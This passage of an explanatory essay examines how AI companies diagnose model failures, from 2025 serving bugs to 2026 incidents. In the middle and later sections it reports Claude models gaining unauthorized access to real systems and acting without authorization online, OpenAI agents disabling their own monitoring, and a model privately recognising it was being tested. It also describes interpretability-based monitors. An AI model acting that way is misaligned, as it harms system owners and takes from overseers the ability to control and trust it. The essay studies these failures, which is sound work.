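- Some answers contained odd characters or broken code.
- The system selected lower-quality output more often than it should have.

The bugs were hard to pin down because their symptoms varied between models and hardware platforms. Engineers who look for a single cause can easily go wrong here. Suppose three bugs cause 50, 30 and 20 of every 100 complaints. If the engineers fix the largest one, half of the complaints will continue, and they may conclude that they fixed the wrong thing. Complaints from users on a platform without that bug also seem to be evidence against it. The same difficulty arises when engineers assume that a machine has only one fault at a time.

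The complaints were still essential because they showed there was something to investigate. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, records that by September 12 the company had identified the root causes and taken steps to address each one. Anthropic kept watching for further problems, closed the incident on September 17 and published a technical account.

Anthropic also stated that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some users had apparently suspected that it did. They could tell that answers had become worse, but not whether the company had weakened the model on purpose or a server had mishandled their requests.

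This diagnosis is more convincing than OpenAI's account of sycophancy. Engineers can repair a specific server bug and then check whether the symptom disappears. Testing whether "too much weight on user feedback" caused the sycophancy requires training another model, and user feedback is only one of many influences in training. In both cases, though, outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's description of its own investigation.

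### Investigations in 2026

By 2026, companies were also investigating harmful actions by AI agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. It also covers an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet.

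In the first three incidents, a configuration error in an outside evaluator's test environment gave the models internet access. The models couldn't have reached those systems without that access, so the error was a cause. But it can't explain the fourth incident, because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The error also doesn't explain why the models used their access as they did.

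Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Its detailed analysis was still under way, and it planned to work with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. The two problems with the models are only a partial explanation. Citing a willingness to do harm may distinguish these incidents from an honest misunderstanding, but it doesn't explain what in training produced that willingness. Anthropic wrote that lasting progress also depends on understanding how such behavior arises.

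The company improved its containment and monitoring before it had that understanding. These measures can reduce harm whatever caused the model's behavior, but they don't stop a model from behaving the same way in a setting with weaker controls. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists another report, from October 9, on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had misbehaved and that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behavior, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

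### Looking inside models for causes

The need for such investigations has changed the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. For years, the team mainly aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely by breaking the model into understandable parts and describing how they interact. This proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now prioritizes work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behavior.

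This is partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. An investigator with only the model's written reasoning may therefore lack the part that explains its action. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's move from ambitious attempts at reverse-engineering models to solving practical problems directly.

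One of the more promising approaches turns a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy learns to describe a set of the model's internal numbers in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal state.

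During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions helped researchers diagnose safety-related behavior and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers then checked these findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. In a separate test on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, AI agents investigated the problem more successfully when they could read such descriptions.

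The checks are necessary because the training doesn't directly reward true or readable explanations. Even an accurate description may not identify a cause, since a model might register that it is in a test and act as it would have otherwise. Researchers can check whether this affected its behavior by removing the signs of a test from the prompt.

A warning can be useful even if it doesn't explain what went wrong. Anthropic already runs monitors on deployed models that are built on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, and a suspicious description can prompt someone to investigate. Lindsey's team cautions that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
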